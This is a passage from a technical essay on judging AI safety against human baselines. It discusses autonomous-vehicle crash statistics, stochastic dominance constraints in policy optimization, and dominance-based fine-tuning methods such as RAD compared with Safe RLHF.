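
| Whose driving the AI replaces | Deaths with people driving | Deaths with the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cross-section of all drivers | 1,350 | 1,000 | 350 fewer |
| Careful drivers only | 500 | 1,000 | 500 more |
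| Impaired drivers only | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 fewer |

For the British Act's second aim, the relevant baseline is the harm from the trips that automated vehicles replace. The national average may be a poor guide to that harm. For example, a robotaxi that mostly takes people home from bars replaces different driving than a car that cautious commuters buy.

This is a good argument for the careful baseline. If careful drivers have the lowest curve of any group, an AI that meets the first-order rule against them also meets it against every mixture that includes worse drivers, so harm per mile can't rise no matter who switches. A regulator who uses the average driver as the baseline has to predict who will switch, which is hard to do before the cars go on sale.

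### Matching the conditions

The human and AI records also have to cover the same conditions. If people had 2 crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on motorways, and drove equally far on each, their average would be 1.25. An AI that drove only on motorways and had 0.8 crashes per million miles would look 36% safer than people, even though it crashed 60% more often than they do on motorways.

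Respondents to the Law Commissions made this point about motorways and buses. Buses are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, so an automated bus should have to match other buses. The Law Commissions wanted automated vehicles compared with British drivers, because road death rates in some American states and EU countries are more than four times Britain's.

An evaluator can adjust for such differences by reweighting the human record to match the AI's mix of places, road types and hours of the day. But each extra condition leaves fewer human crashes in each category. In Britain, the local figures are also less reliable because some police forces have had problems collecting the data.

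The two records also need the same definition of an event. American rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, though as of 2024, according to Brookings, they did not require companies to report miles driven. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes. This underreporting can greatly affect a dominance test. In the earlier worked example, people caused 190 minor and 10 severe harms in 10,000 tasks. If their records included only half of the minor harms, their total would appear to be 195 instead of 290. System B, with a complete record and a total of 270, would then fail the second-order rule that it should meet. If the records included only 40% of the minor harms, people would appear to cause harm in 86 tasks, and even System A, with 100, would fail the first-order rule.

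Under-reporting mostly affects minor harms, since deaths are hard to miss, so the correction for it has to vary with severity. A single factor for all crashes would overstate how often human drivers cause severe harm and let a dangerous AI pass. Correcting for under-reporting also favours the manufacturer, because adding unreported crashes to the human record makes the AI look better. A regulator should therefore ask whether the AI passes under both low and high estimates of under-reporting.

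Insurance claims avoid part of the problem, because a claim is the same kind of event whether a person or a computer was driving. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports the results of an insurance study of Waymo's robotaxis that used two human baselines:

| Human baseline | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
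|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of newer vehicles with modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The choice of baseline seems to matter little for Waymo only because its margin was so wide. Its robotaxis had 8% as many injury claims as all drivers and 10% as many as drivers of newer vehicles. These rounded percentages imply that drivers of newer vehicles had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and the same calculation gives about 14% fewer damage claims. An AI with 10% fewer injury claims than all drivers would therefore pass if compared with all drivers but fail if compared with drivers of newer vehicles. Part of the gap between the two groups of drivers may come from who buys new cars rather than from the cars' equipment.

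Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for British insurers, proposed the strictest version of the equipment standard. Its baseline is a competent driver using the most advanced driver assistance available in the country. This baseline makes more sense for a private buyer choosing between two new cars than for a robotaxi passenger who would otherwise have driven a fifteen-year-old hatchback.

### Whether the baseline should move

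Human driving changes over time, partly because cars change. The department's 2024 response cites an assessment that low-speed automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes by 38%. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeded and traffic stayed the same, an AI that only matched the 2022 to 2024 rate would kill or seriously injure nearly three times as many people per mile as the 2035 average.

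The European Transport Safety Council wants regulators to use recent accident data for the same area and service, and to set the requirement above current performance. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, suggested to the Law Commissions that automated vehicles should start 5% better than people and improve by another 5% every other year. Manufacturers can plan for a published schedule like this. If the baseline instead followed the human record, a compliant system could become non-compliant without any change to the system itself.

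The human record can also get worse. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) notes that in 2015 the United States had its largest increase in road deaths in over fifty years. It would be strange to relax the requirement for machines because people had started driving worse, so a moving baseline should probably only become stricter.

Automated vehicles can distort the human baseline. In the motorway example, if they took over all motorway driving, the human average would rise from 1.25 crashes per million miles to 2, although nobody drove worse. One respondent to the British government also warned that very cautious automated cars might provoke people into driving more aggressively. The extra crashes would raise the human crash rate and make the test easier for the AI to pass. Matching by road type corrects for the shift in traffic. To detect the change in behaviour,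 an evaluator would need human records from similar places with few automated vehicles.

An unaided person is the right baseline only where people would really work unaided. As driver assistance spreads, "human" driving records increasingly reflect a person and an AI working together, as the records of programmers who use coding assistants already do. If the practical alternative to a driverless car is a person with automatic braking, removing the person is safe only if the driverless car does at least as well as the person and the braking system together, even though this holds the AI to a standard that another AI helped to set.

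### What the public wants and the cost of waiting

There is little evidence on how much safer the public wants machines to be. Driverless Futures?, a group that studies public attitudes to self-driving cars, told the Law Commissions about early research in which a sizeable share of people wanted self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times safer than ordinary ones, a level of safety similar to that of rail and air travel. For American roads, that would mean one death per 7.5 billion miles. A fleet would have to drive more than 22 billion miles without a death to demonstrate that rate, over a hundred times the 200 million miles that Waymo had driven by February 2026.

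The British workshops, with 84 participants, suggest more modest demands. Most participants rejected the average driver as a baseline but accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average. Some still wanted more, and one said of automated vehicles that "it's got to be the best". Another participant thought automated cars deserve the same leniency that people get after an accident. The researchers did not try to measure national opinion, so the workshops show the range of views but not how common each is. The department's consultation cites a separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities, in which safety was not a priority for many respondents, though a standard above careful and competent could still increase support significantly.

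People have reasons to demand more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver. The Law Commissions note that risks seem less acceptable when they are new or when other people impose them. A pedestrian, for example, has no say in whether a robotaxi uses the street.

The main reply is that waiting leads to more deaths, as in RAND's 2017 modelling. Writing for RAND in 2016, Nidhi Kalra argued that it seems sensible to allow automated vehicles once they are judged safer than the average driver. On the numbers above, refusing the AI with one death per 100 million miles would lead to 350 more deaths per 100 billion miles if it would have replaced a cross-section of drivers, but 500 fewer if it would have replaced only careful drivers. Kalra's argument therefore needs evidence about who would switch. A standard low enough to frighten passengers away would also delay the benefits, which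 is one reason the department gives for not setting the standard below careful and competent.

Kalra also described a bolder argument, that vehicles worse than the average driver should be allowed if early use makes them improve faster. Any rule that requires the AI to be no riskier than people excludes this, and the Law Commissions found nobody in their consultations who thought the economic or social benefits would justify more road injuries. The argument also assumes that cars learn things on public roads without a safety driver that they could not learn with one. If a safety driver can prevent most of the early crashes while the system collects the same data, there is little reason to accept the extra deaths.

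## Optimizing a policy under a dominance constraint

Once a regulator has settled the harm measure, the order of dominance and the human baseline, a developer can use them to design an AI as well as to test it. The developer looks for the most useful policy (a rule for what the AI does in each situation) among those whose harm distribution meets the standard. *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) introduced problems of this kind and illustrated them with an investor who wants the highest average return from a portfolio that dominates a reference portfolio. For an AI, the constraint applies to harm instead of returns, and the human baseline replaces the reference portfolio.

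### The linear program

Let z be the policy, b(z) its benefit, such as the number of deliveries it completes, and X(z) the harm it causes. Under the second-order rule, the problem is

maximize b(z)

subject to E[max(X(z) − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − t, 0)] for every t.

There is a condition for every number t, but a human record contains only finitely many levels of harm, and it is enough to check the condition at those levels. Between two neighbouring levels, the human expected excess is linear in t. The AI's expected excess is convex, so it never rises above the straight line joining its own values at the two levels. If the AI does no worse than people at both levels, it therefore does no worse between them. At the highest human level, the human expected excess is zero, so the AI's must be zero too, and it stays zero above that level because it can't increase with t. Below the lowest level, the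 human expected excess grows by one unit for every unit that t falls, and the AI's can't grow faster than that.

Suppose the human levels are y(1) to y(m), with probabilities q(1) to q(m). The AI faces a list of scenarios, where scenario s has probability p(s) and policy z causes harm h(s, z) in it. The problem becomes

maximize b(z)

subject to e(i, s) ≥ h(s, z) − y(i) and e(i, s) ≥ 0, for every level i and scenario s,

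and Σₛ p(s) e(i, s) ≤ Σₖ q(k) max(y(k) − y(i), 0), for every level i.

The slack variable e(i, s) stands for the AI's harm above level i in scenario s. A solver may set it higher than the true excess, but this only uses up more of the limit in the last line, so it can't make a bad policy pass. The right-hand side of that line contains only human data, so the developer can calculate it in advance.

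If benefit and harm are both linear in z, this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. They are linear when a developer divides work among a few existing systems and harm is proportional to each system's share, but they are not linear in the weights of a neural network.

The equivalent CVaR rule is less convenient. Unless all scenarios are equally likely, the CVaR levels to check depend on the policy, so the developer doesn't know them in advance.

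### Four kinds of day

Suppose a company has the same amount of work every day, and four kinds of day are equally likely. People would cause harm of 0, 1, 2 and 9 on the four kinds of day, respectively. A fast AI system would cause 0, 0, 0 and 16, and a cautious one would cause 1 on every kind of day. The fast system is more productive, so the company wants to give it the largest share x of each day's work that the rule allows, and give the cautious system the rest. Together they would cause harm of 1 − x on each of the first three kinds of day and 1 + 15x on the fourth.

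| Harm level | Human expected excess | AI expected excess | Largest x allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 + 3x | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.75x | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.75x − 0.25, or 0 if that is negative | 0.533 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.75x − 2, or 0 if that is negative | 0.533 |

A limit on average harm uses only the first row and allows x up to 0.667. At that share, harm on the worst kind of day is 11, compared with 9 for people. The second-order rule requires all four rows, so it allows x only up to 0.533 (exactly 8/15). Harm is then 0.467 on three kinds of day and 9 on the fourth, and the average is 2.6, compared with 3 for people. The stricter rule lowers the largest share the company can give the fast system by a fifth.

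The company must split the work within each day to get this result. If it picked one system at random each morning to do the whole day's work, a harm of 16 would remain possible, and the second-order rule wouldn't allow any use of the fast system. Whether a split reduces the worst harm depends on what the regulator counts. Halving a fleet may halve its crashes per day, but giving an AI half as many patients doesn't make a fatal error any less harmful to the patient who dies.

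### Why the first-order rule is harder

No value of x meets the first-order rule. People cause no harm on a quarter of days, while the two systems together cause some harm every day unless x is 1. When x is 1, the worst day's harm is 16. Even the cautious system fails on its own, although its average harm is a third of the human average and its worst day causes a ninth of the harm of the worst human day.

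The shares the rule allows can also change abruptly. If the harm on people's mildest day were 0.46 instead of 0, the rule would still allow no share. At 0.47, it would allow shares from 0.530 to 0.533. At 0.5, the company would have to give the fast system at least half of the work, because the cautious system does too much minor harm.

*Stability and Sensitivity of Optimization Problems with First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński) gives a condition that rules out such jumps. Roughly, when the probabilities vary smoothly, the developer must be able to adjust the best policy in some direction that gains slack in the constraint at every harm level at once. A small error in either distribution then changes the best achievable benefit at most in proportion. The paper applies the dominance constraint only between two chosen harm levels, because at the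 extremes both exceedance probabilities approach 0 or 1 and no policy can have slack.

Optimizing under a first-order rule is difficult because a mixture of two acceptable policies can be unacceptable. Suppose people cause a harm of 10 on half of days and none on the rest. Two AI systems do the same, but on opposite days, so each meets the first-order rule. If they split the work equally, harm is 5 every day. The mixture fails the first-order rule because some harm is now certain, although it meets the second-order rule. Each system's share of the work can only be 0 or 1, so a solver can't move gradually between them. *Portfolio Reshaping under 1st Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Norkin and Pichler, 2023) explains that the permitted region may be non-convex and consist of separate pieces, which makes these problems much harder than second-order ones.

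The usual solution is to add yes/no variables. Let v(i, s) be 1 if harm in scenario s may exceed level i, and 0 if it may not. With M as a number larger than any possible harm, the constraints are

h(s, z) ≤ y(i) + M v(i, s), for every level i and scenario s,

and Σₛ p(s) v(i, s) ≤ P(Y > y(i)), for every level i.

The second line limits how often harm may exceed each level. One condition per level is again enough, because the human exceedance curve is flat between levels and the AI's curve never rises as the level increases. The four-day example needs 16 yes/no variables. A thousand levels and a thousand scenarios would need a million, and in the worst case a solver must search an enormous number of combinations.

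Luedtke (2008), in *New Formulations for Optimization Under Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, found more compact versions of both rules. In the simplest case, all scenarios and all human outcomes are equally likely. The solver then uses yes/no variables to pair each AI scenario with one human outcome, using every human outcome once. Requiring the AI's harm in each scenario to be no higher than the harm in the paired human outcome enforces the first-order rule.

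If the solver may use fractions instead, the limit in each scenario becomes a weighted average of human outcomes, and the result is exactly the second-order rule. With x at 0.533, for example, the fourth kind of day takes the human outcome of 9. The other three kinds each take a third of each of the outcomes 0, 1 and 2, so each has a limit of 1. With a thousand human outcomes and a thousand scenarios, the problem still has about a million variables, but the number of constraints falls from about a million to a few thousand.

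*Semi-Infinite Probabilistic Optimization* (2004) extends Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's theory to the first-order rule. It shows that making the first-order relation convex turns it into the second-order one under fairly weak assumptions. This is a further, practical argument for the second-order rule.

Norkin and Pichler's own method also works when harm isn't linear in the policy. If a candidate policy breaks the first-order rule, the method moves it in a straight line towards a known permitted policy until it complies. It then scores the moved policy and adds a penalty for the distance moved. This removes the constraints, but the score can have jumps and many local optima, so the solver still needs a global search. Their examples use portfolios with at most ten components.

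### The penalty that the rule implies

In optimization, each constraint has a multiplier, which is the price of tightening it slightly. If μ(i) is the multiplier for harm level i, the constraints together act like a penalty on harm:

d(h) = Σᵢ μ(i) max(h − y(i), 0).

Multipliers are never negative, so d is convex and never falls as harm rises, which makes it one of the attitudes to harm that the second-order rule has to satisfy. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved the corresponding result for gains, where the multipliers form a utility function that is concave and never decreasing. For harm, the best policy under the constraint also maximizes benefit minus the expected value of d. Solving the constrained problem determines d, so nobody has to choose it beforehand.

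In the four-day example, suppose the company gains 1 unit of benefit if it moves all the work from the cautious system to the fast one. Each unit of x adds 3.75 units of expected harm above level 2, so a penalty of 1/3.75, or 0.267, per unit of that harm exactly cancels the benefit. A manager who applied this penalty would be equally satisfied with any share from 0.067 to 1, including the right answer, x = 0.533. A developer who used the penalty and dropped the constraint could therefore end up giving all the work to the fast system. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.267 for each unit of expected harm above level 9 does enforce the limit.

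The multipliers also show the levels of harm at which the constraint restricts productivity, here 2 and 9. They don't measure how bad those harms are, because they would change with a different human record or a third AI system.

### Decisions in sequence

An AI driver or medical assistant makes many decisions, and each one affects the situations it faces later. A Markov decision process is the standard model of such sequences of decisions. At each step, the agent's state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2018) shows how to add a second-order dominance constraint to this model and still obtain a linear program.

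Their unknowns are long-run frequencies, so μ(s, a) is now the share of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The average reward is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), and the expected excess over level i is Σ μ(s, a) max(h(s, a) − y(i), 0). Both are linear in μ. The solution also gives the policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total share of steps spent in s.

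The kinds of day in the earlier example can serve as states. Suppose the AI recognizes the kind of day each morning and then gives all of the day's work to one system. If it uses the fast system on the first three kinds and the cautious one on the fourth, the harm is 0, 0, 0 and 1. This meets both rules, and the fast system does 75% of the work, more than even the average-harm limit allowed when the split was the same every day. If an AI can recognize dangerous conditions, it may give up very little by following a strict rule.

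The first-order rule is also linear in this model, because the share of steps with harm above t is the sum of μ(s, a) over the state–action pairs that cause more than t. The policy changes how often each harm occurs, not its size, so yes/no variables are unnecessary. Haskell and Jain note that their method also works with many other stochastic orders. The multipliers in their model again form a function that assigns a value to each outcome, so the agent can plan as usual with a penalty for harm in each step's reward.

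The constraint has two weaknesses as a safety rule. It compares harm per step, so ten successive harms to one patient count the same as one harm to each of ten patients. It also applies to the long-run average, which no finite period can change, so an AI could do far more harm than people in its first year and still satisfy the constraint.

A developer could instead limit total harm over a shift or a course of treatment, but this creates a time consistency problem, because a plan that is acceptable at the start may break the same rule halfway through. Suppose people cause a harm of 10 on half of afternoons and none on the others, regardless of how the morning went. An AI causes a harm of 10 if it works fast in the afternoon and none if it works slowly. Half of mornings are quiet, and the AI gets more done by working fast after quiet mornings and slowly after busy ones. Before the day begins,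 this plan's harm distribution matches the human one, so it meets both rules. At noon after a quiet morning, the plan is certain to cause a harm of 10, so it fails. If the AI makes a new plan at noon, it will work fast after half of the quiet mornings and half of the busy ones, which causes as much harm over the year but gets less done.

A regulator could hold the AI to its original plan, but people exposed to it after quiet mornings could fairly object that they face twice the human risk. Applying the rule at every stage protects them but reduces output. Separate tests for each stage can also miss harm that accumulates across stages. Suppose that every day people cause a harm of 10 in either the morning or the afternoon, with equal probability, but never in both because they take more care after an accident. An AI causes a harm of 10 in both halves of the day or in neither, also with equal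 probability. In each half-day, the AI's distribution of harm matches the human one, but its daily total is 0 or 20, while the human total is always 10.

To catch this, the afternoon baseline has to depend on what happened in the morning. *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport* (Dentcheva and Yi, 2025) describes choosing a suitable benchmark for multistage decisions as especially difficult. A benchmark for an AI driver would require records of how people drive after a near miss, after six hours at the wheel and after many other histories, and most of these records would be short.

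### Larger problems and higher orders

Rare harms require large samples, which the linear program handles badly. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which standard solvers could process at most 512 samples within an hour. Ten times as many samples would need about a hundred times the memory and up to a thousand times the computation. In the first worked example, people caused severe harm in 10 of 10,000 tasks, so a sample of 512 tasks has about a 60% chance of containing no such case.

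Dai and colleagues' alternative, light-SD, needs only about ten times as much of each. It draws a batch of outcomes from the current policy and from the benchmark, and finds the thresholds at which the policy breaks the rule. It uses these thresholds to build a penalty function like d above, adjusts the policy slightly to reduce the penalty or increase the benefit, and repeats with a new batch. Dai and colleagues proved that this approaches the best policy under the second-order rule if the problem is concave, which it generally isn't when the policy is a neural network.

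In a test with eight types of investment and 22 years of returns, the reference portfolio had an expected return of 10.6%. The best permitted portfolios returned 10.65% under the first-order rule and 11.00% under the second-order rule. Light-SD found the best portfolio under the second-order rule. Under the first-order rule, it found a portfolio with a return within 0.19% of the best, but that portfolio broke the rule at 5.4% of the thresholds. Using a second-order solution instead broke the first-order rule at 26% of them. These percentages, like the share of quantiles in the wrong order, do not account for severity, so a developer would need to check the final policy separately, especially at the severe end of the distribution.

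*Beyond Expectations*, by Cen, Mei and colleagues, makes dominance the objective of learning instead of a constraint. It extends the ordering to compare any two distributions, including those whose curves cross. This helps when a training program must be able to rank any two policies, but the extended ordering, like a spectral risk measure, no longer guarantees unanimity.

Higher-order dominance constraints are also difficult to enforce because they must hold at infinitely many thresholds. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) reduces these to the points where the two curves have the same slope, since the gap can only be narrowest there. The method also covers non-integer orders, but not the first order, where the curves can jump. The solver must find the points again whenever the policy changes. A higher order is unlikely to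 give a developer much more freedom. In the four-day example, every order above the second still limits the fast system to 0.533, because none allows harm above the human maximum of 9.

### When no policy meets the rule

Sometimes every available policy fails. For example, if the cautious system could do at most 30% of the work, x would be at least 0.7, which is too high to satisfy the second-order rule. An ordinary solver would report only that the problem is infeasible, not how far the AI is from passing.

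Dentcheva and Yi replace the constraint with a penalty on the distance between the policy's distribution and the nearest one that satisfies it. They use optimal transport, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For a single harm score, the simplest such distance is the average gap between matching quantiles. At x = 0.7, harm is 0.3 on three kinds of day and 11.5 on the fourth. Reducing 11.5 to 9 on that quarter of days would be enough to comply, so the distance is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. For the fast system alone, it is 1.75.

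The developer chooses the weight of the penalty. If the cautious system can do any amount of the work, a weight above 0.267 keeps x at 0.533, so the penalty has the same effect as the constraint. With a lower weight, the company gives all the work to the fast system. This threshold matches the one in the section on multipliers because the distance here equals the expected excess above 9.

Dentcheva and Yi mention radiation therapy design as one application, because the ideal may be unattainable but doctors still want to come close to it. The case for relaxing the rule is weaker when people can keep doing the work and already meet the standard by definition. In that case, a system's distance from the standard is more useful for deciding how to improve the system than for deciding whether to approve it.

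### When the baseline is uncertain

An optimized policy tends to take as much risk as the rule allows. At x = 0.533, the AI's expected excess equals the human one at harm levels 2 and 9, so even a small overestimate of human harm can make the chosen policy riskier than people. If the worst human harm were w instead of 9, the largest permitted share would be (w − 1)/15 for values of w near 9. A developer who knew only that w was between 7 and 11 could use the lowest value and limit x to 0.4. This is a robust version of the rule, which requires the AI to comply under every baseline in a stated set.

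Mei, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Distributionally robust second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization with Wasserstein distance*, use the set of all distributions within a chosen transport distance of the recorded one. In their model, the same uncertain conditions determine both the decision's outcome and the benchmark. This suits driving, where an icy winter affects human drivers as well as automated ones.

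Updating the human baseline along with the AI's conditions can also make the robust rule less restrictive. Suppose the fourth kind of day might make up 30% of days instead of 25%, while the other three remain equally likely. If the developer applies this change to both, the share x can still be 0.533, because people and the AI both cause a harm of 9 on those days. If the developer changes only the AI's conditions and keeps the old human figures, the largest allowed share falls to 0.456.

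The exact robust problem is hard to solve because it has infinitely many distributions and infinitely many thresholds. Mei and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first method checks only a finite sample of thresholds and possible conditions, which gives a linear program but may allow a policy that fails in a case outside the sample. The second divides the range of thresholds into intervals and sets a slightly stricter requirement than the rule does in each. This sacrifices some benefit, but less as the intervals get narrower. The second method is better for a safety rule because any policy that meets the stricter requirements also meets the original ones.

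## Training AI systems to stay within a reference distribution

Linear programs are unsuitable for training language models, which have billions of adjustable weights. Developers instead train these models by sampling answers, scoring them and making high-scoring answers more likely. Chittepu and colleagues' method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), adds a dominance comparison to the scores. Other methods start from human behaviour and limit how far the AI may depart from it.

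### How RAD works

RAD modifies Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which people compare pairs of answers and say which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, and each model assigns a number to any answer. If one answer's cost is c higher than another's, the odds under the cost model that a person would call it the more harmful answer are e^c to 1.

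Safe RLHF then trains the language model to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. It also penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution is from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training.

RAD keeps the reward and the penalty but replaces the limit on average cost. The developer samples answers from the trained model and the reference model, scores them with the cost model and sorts the scores. This gives N cost quantiles for the trained model, x(1) to x(N), and N for the reference, y(1) to y(N). The gap measure is

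G = (1/N) Σᵢ max(y(i) − x(i), 0),

and the constraint is G ≥ κ, where κ is the smallest improvement the developer will accept.

G is also the solution to an optimal transport problem. If pairing a trained cost x with a reference cost y incurs a charge of max(y − x, 0), G is the lowest average charge over all ways of pairing the trained costs with the reference costs. Sorting both sets of costs finds the best pairing, but that pairing can change abruptly when the costs change slightly, which makes training unstable. Chittepu and colleagues therefore let each cost pair partly with several others. They start with a table containing exp(−charge/χ) for every pair, with χ = 0.01, and apply Sinkhorn iterations, which rescale the rows so that each adds up to 1/N, then the columns, and repeat until the rows and columns all add up to 1/N.

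The smoothed problem shows how much G would rise if each quantile x(i) fell slightly. Call this s(i). During training, an answer with cost c receives the score

reward + λ Σ s(i), summed over the quantiles with x(i) ≥ c.

Low-cost answers become more common because they receive a bonus from nearly every quantile, while high-cost answers receive one from few. The multiplier λ rises while G is below κ and falls when G exceeds κ.

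The exact gradient would also divide each s(i) by the probability density of costs near x(i). Chittepu and colleagues leave out this division because the density is unknown. Costs are usually sparse at the severe end, so the omission gives the worst answers less influence than the exact gradient would.

The developer can weight each quantile's gap to target a particular spectral risk measure. For CVaR over the worst 10% of answers, the weight is 10 on that tenth and zero elsewhere. Other weightings rise gradually, for example in proportion to the quantile level or its square. RAD can also target value at risk (VaR), a single quantile, although this isn't a spectral measure.

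### The experiment

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to follow instructions, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements about answers, and set κ to 10. For Safe RLHF, they set the limit on average cost at −10, which is equivalent because the reference's average cost was about zero. Both settings required a large reduction in cost, since a difference of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

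The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's answers and 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. The table compares seven versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

| RAD weighting | Share of safe answers | Difference in average cost | Difference in target risk measure | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
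| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38% / 40% |
| VaR | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 29% / 25% |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34% / 29% |
| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 30% / 21% |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28% / 20% |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 25% / 26% |

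Positive differences favour RAD. Their scale is arbitrary and changes with the weighting, so the sizes in the fourth column aren't comparable between rows.

The CVaR version has the clearest result. It gave the highest share of safe answers and reduced the risk measure it targeted, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. A developer who cares mainly about the worst answers might accept that trade-off. No version clearly improved on Safe RLHF's average cost. The uniform and VaR versions gave a lower share of safe answers than Safe RLHF's 93%, although Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produce a higher share than the baselines.

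The researchers tested RAD on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They hadn't used these prompts in training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two answers was less harmful. Every version of RAD beat the reference model in 67% to 77% of comparisons. Against Safe RLHF, the power and exponential versions won noticeably more often than they lost, and the uniform version won about as often as it lost.

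The extra safety sometimes made answers less helpful. The VaR, CVaR and linear versions got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model than Safe RLHF did, and the others scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

### What the constraint guarantees

RAD's constraint is weaker than dominance. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 5, and a new policy has a cost of 0 nine times in ten and 20 once in ten. G is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the new policy passes for any κ up to 4.5, although its worst cost is four times the reference's and it fails both the first-order and second-order dominance rules. If its worst cost were 2,000 instead of 20, G would still be 4.5, but its average cost would be 200, forty times the reference's.

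The sum leaves out every quantile at which the new policy is worse. The total of those omitted gaps is the reverse violation,

R = (1/N) Σᵢ max(x(i) − y(i), 0),

which is 1.5 in the original example. Strict first-order dominance requires R = 0. RAD requires only a large G.

G minus R is the reduction in average cost, here 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. Since R can't be negative, any policy that lowers average cost by κ also has a G of at least κ. With uniform weights and equivalent limits, RAD therefore permits every policy Safe RLHF's constraint permits, and some it forbids. With κ = 4, for example, the new policy would satisfy RAD's constraint but not a limit on average cost.

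Weighting the tail detects the problem in this example, because the worst tenth of the new policy's costs are all 20. But the same problem can occur within the tail. If the cost is 20 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, nine tenths of the costs in the worst tenth are 0, and the CVaR version of G is again 4.5. A direct limit on CVaR would be stricter. Since the CVaR version's constraint doesn't enforce dominance, its good results probably come from concentrating training on bad answers.

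Chittepu and colleagues note that the targeted risk measure is certain to fall by κ only if reverse violations vanish. Otherwise, the guaranteed reduction is κ − R, which may be negative. They report that R typically approaches zero near the end of training, but their results give only G − R, which doesn't show whether any quantile got worse. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), whose method adjusts a model's answers during generation instead of retraining it, describes RAD as imposing a dominance constraint, which fits RAD's aim better than it fits the formula.

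A developer could fix this by limiting R directly, with a tolerance for sampling error. The squared violation ratio that Nitsure and colleagues use would also detect the problem. The ratio is 0.5 in the example because the one large loss weighs as much as the nine smaller gains.

Even a corrected version wouldn't show that the AI was as safe as people. The reference was a language model that gave unsafe answers 45% of the time, and harm was measured by a cost model's score rather than by actual damage. The same cost model guided the training and counted the safe answers, so if it scored an unsafe answer as safe, the error would affect both the training and the evaluation. Apart from the KL penalty, RAD uses only the cost quantiles of the reference model's answers, so a developer could replace those answers with ones that people wrote to the same prompts.

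### Other training methods based on dominance

RAD's use of optimal transport builds on *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024). That method sorts the rewards of answers that people chose and of answers that people rejected, and adds a penalty wherever a chosen quantile fails to exceed the matching rejected one by a margin. The chosen and rejected answers don't need to come in pairs. The penalty pushes the rewards of good training examples to dominate those of bad ones, which makes the model better at preferring good answers but doesn't limit the harm its own answers cause.

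Kaya and colleagues use the largest violation instead of a sum, so improvements elsewhere can't offset it. Their algorithm stops when no available policy can improve on the current one by more than a small amount. Meeting this condition doesn't show that the policy is as safe as an outside baseline.

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that never trades one person's interests for another's. It moves probability from output A to output B only if every user ranks B at least as high as A. Each move preserves first-order dominance over the initial policy for every user, whatever numerical values they would assign to the outputs in keeping with their rankings. In a test with a simulated robot and two users who wanted different routes, the researchers paired 100 new routes with 100 old ones. One user preferred the new route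 in 100% of pairs and the other in 98.8%. A competing method with a larger average improvement reached 100% and 41%. If the users were pedestrians and car occupants, the same approach could prevent a shift of risk between them.

Other researchers use human demonstrations as the reference. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) trains an imitator to dominate the demonstrations under a range of possible reward functions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu) reduces dominance violations to infer what experts value. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) compares short stretches of behaviour as well as whole runs, and focuses on the stretches where the imitator falls furthest short. In driving, this could pick out a dangerous merge during an otherwise good trip.

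### Choosing from the best human actions

All of these methods need some score or ranking of outcomes, and any harm this measure misses can grow unnoticed. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), avoids this by limiting how often the AI takes each action relative to how often people take it. A quantilizer ranks human actions by usefulness, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them at random in proportion to how often people take them.

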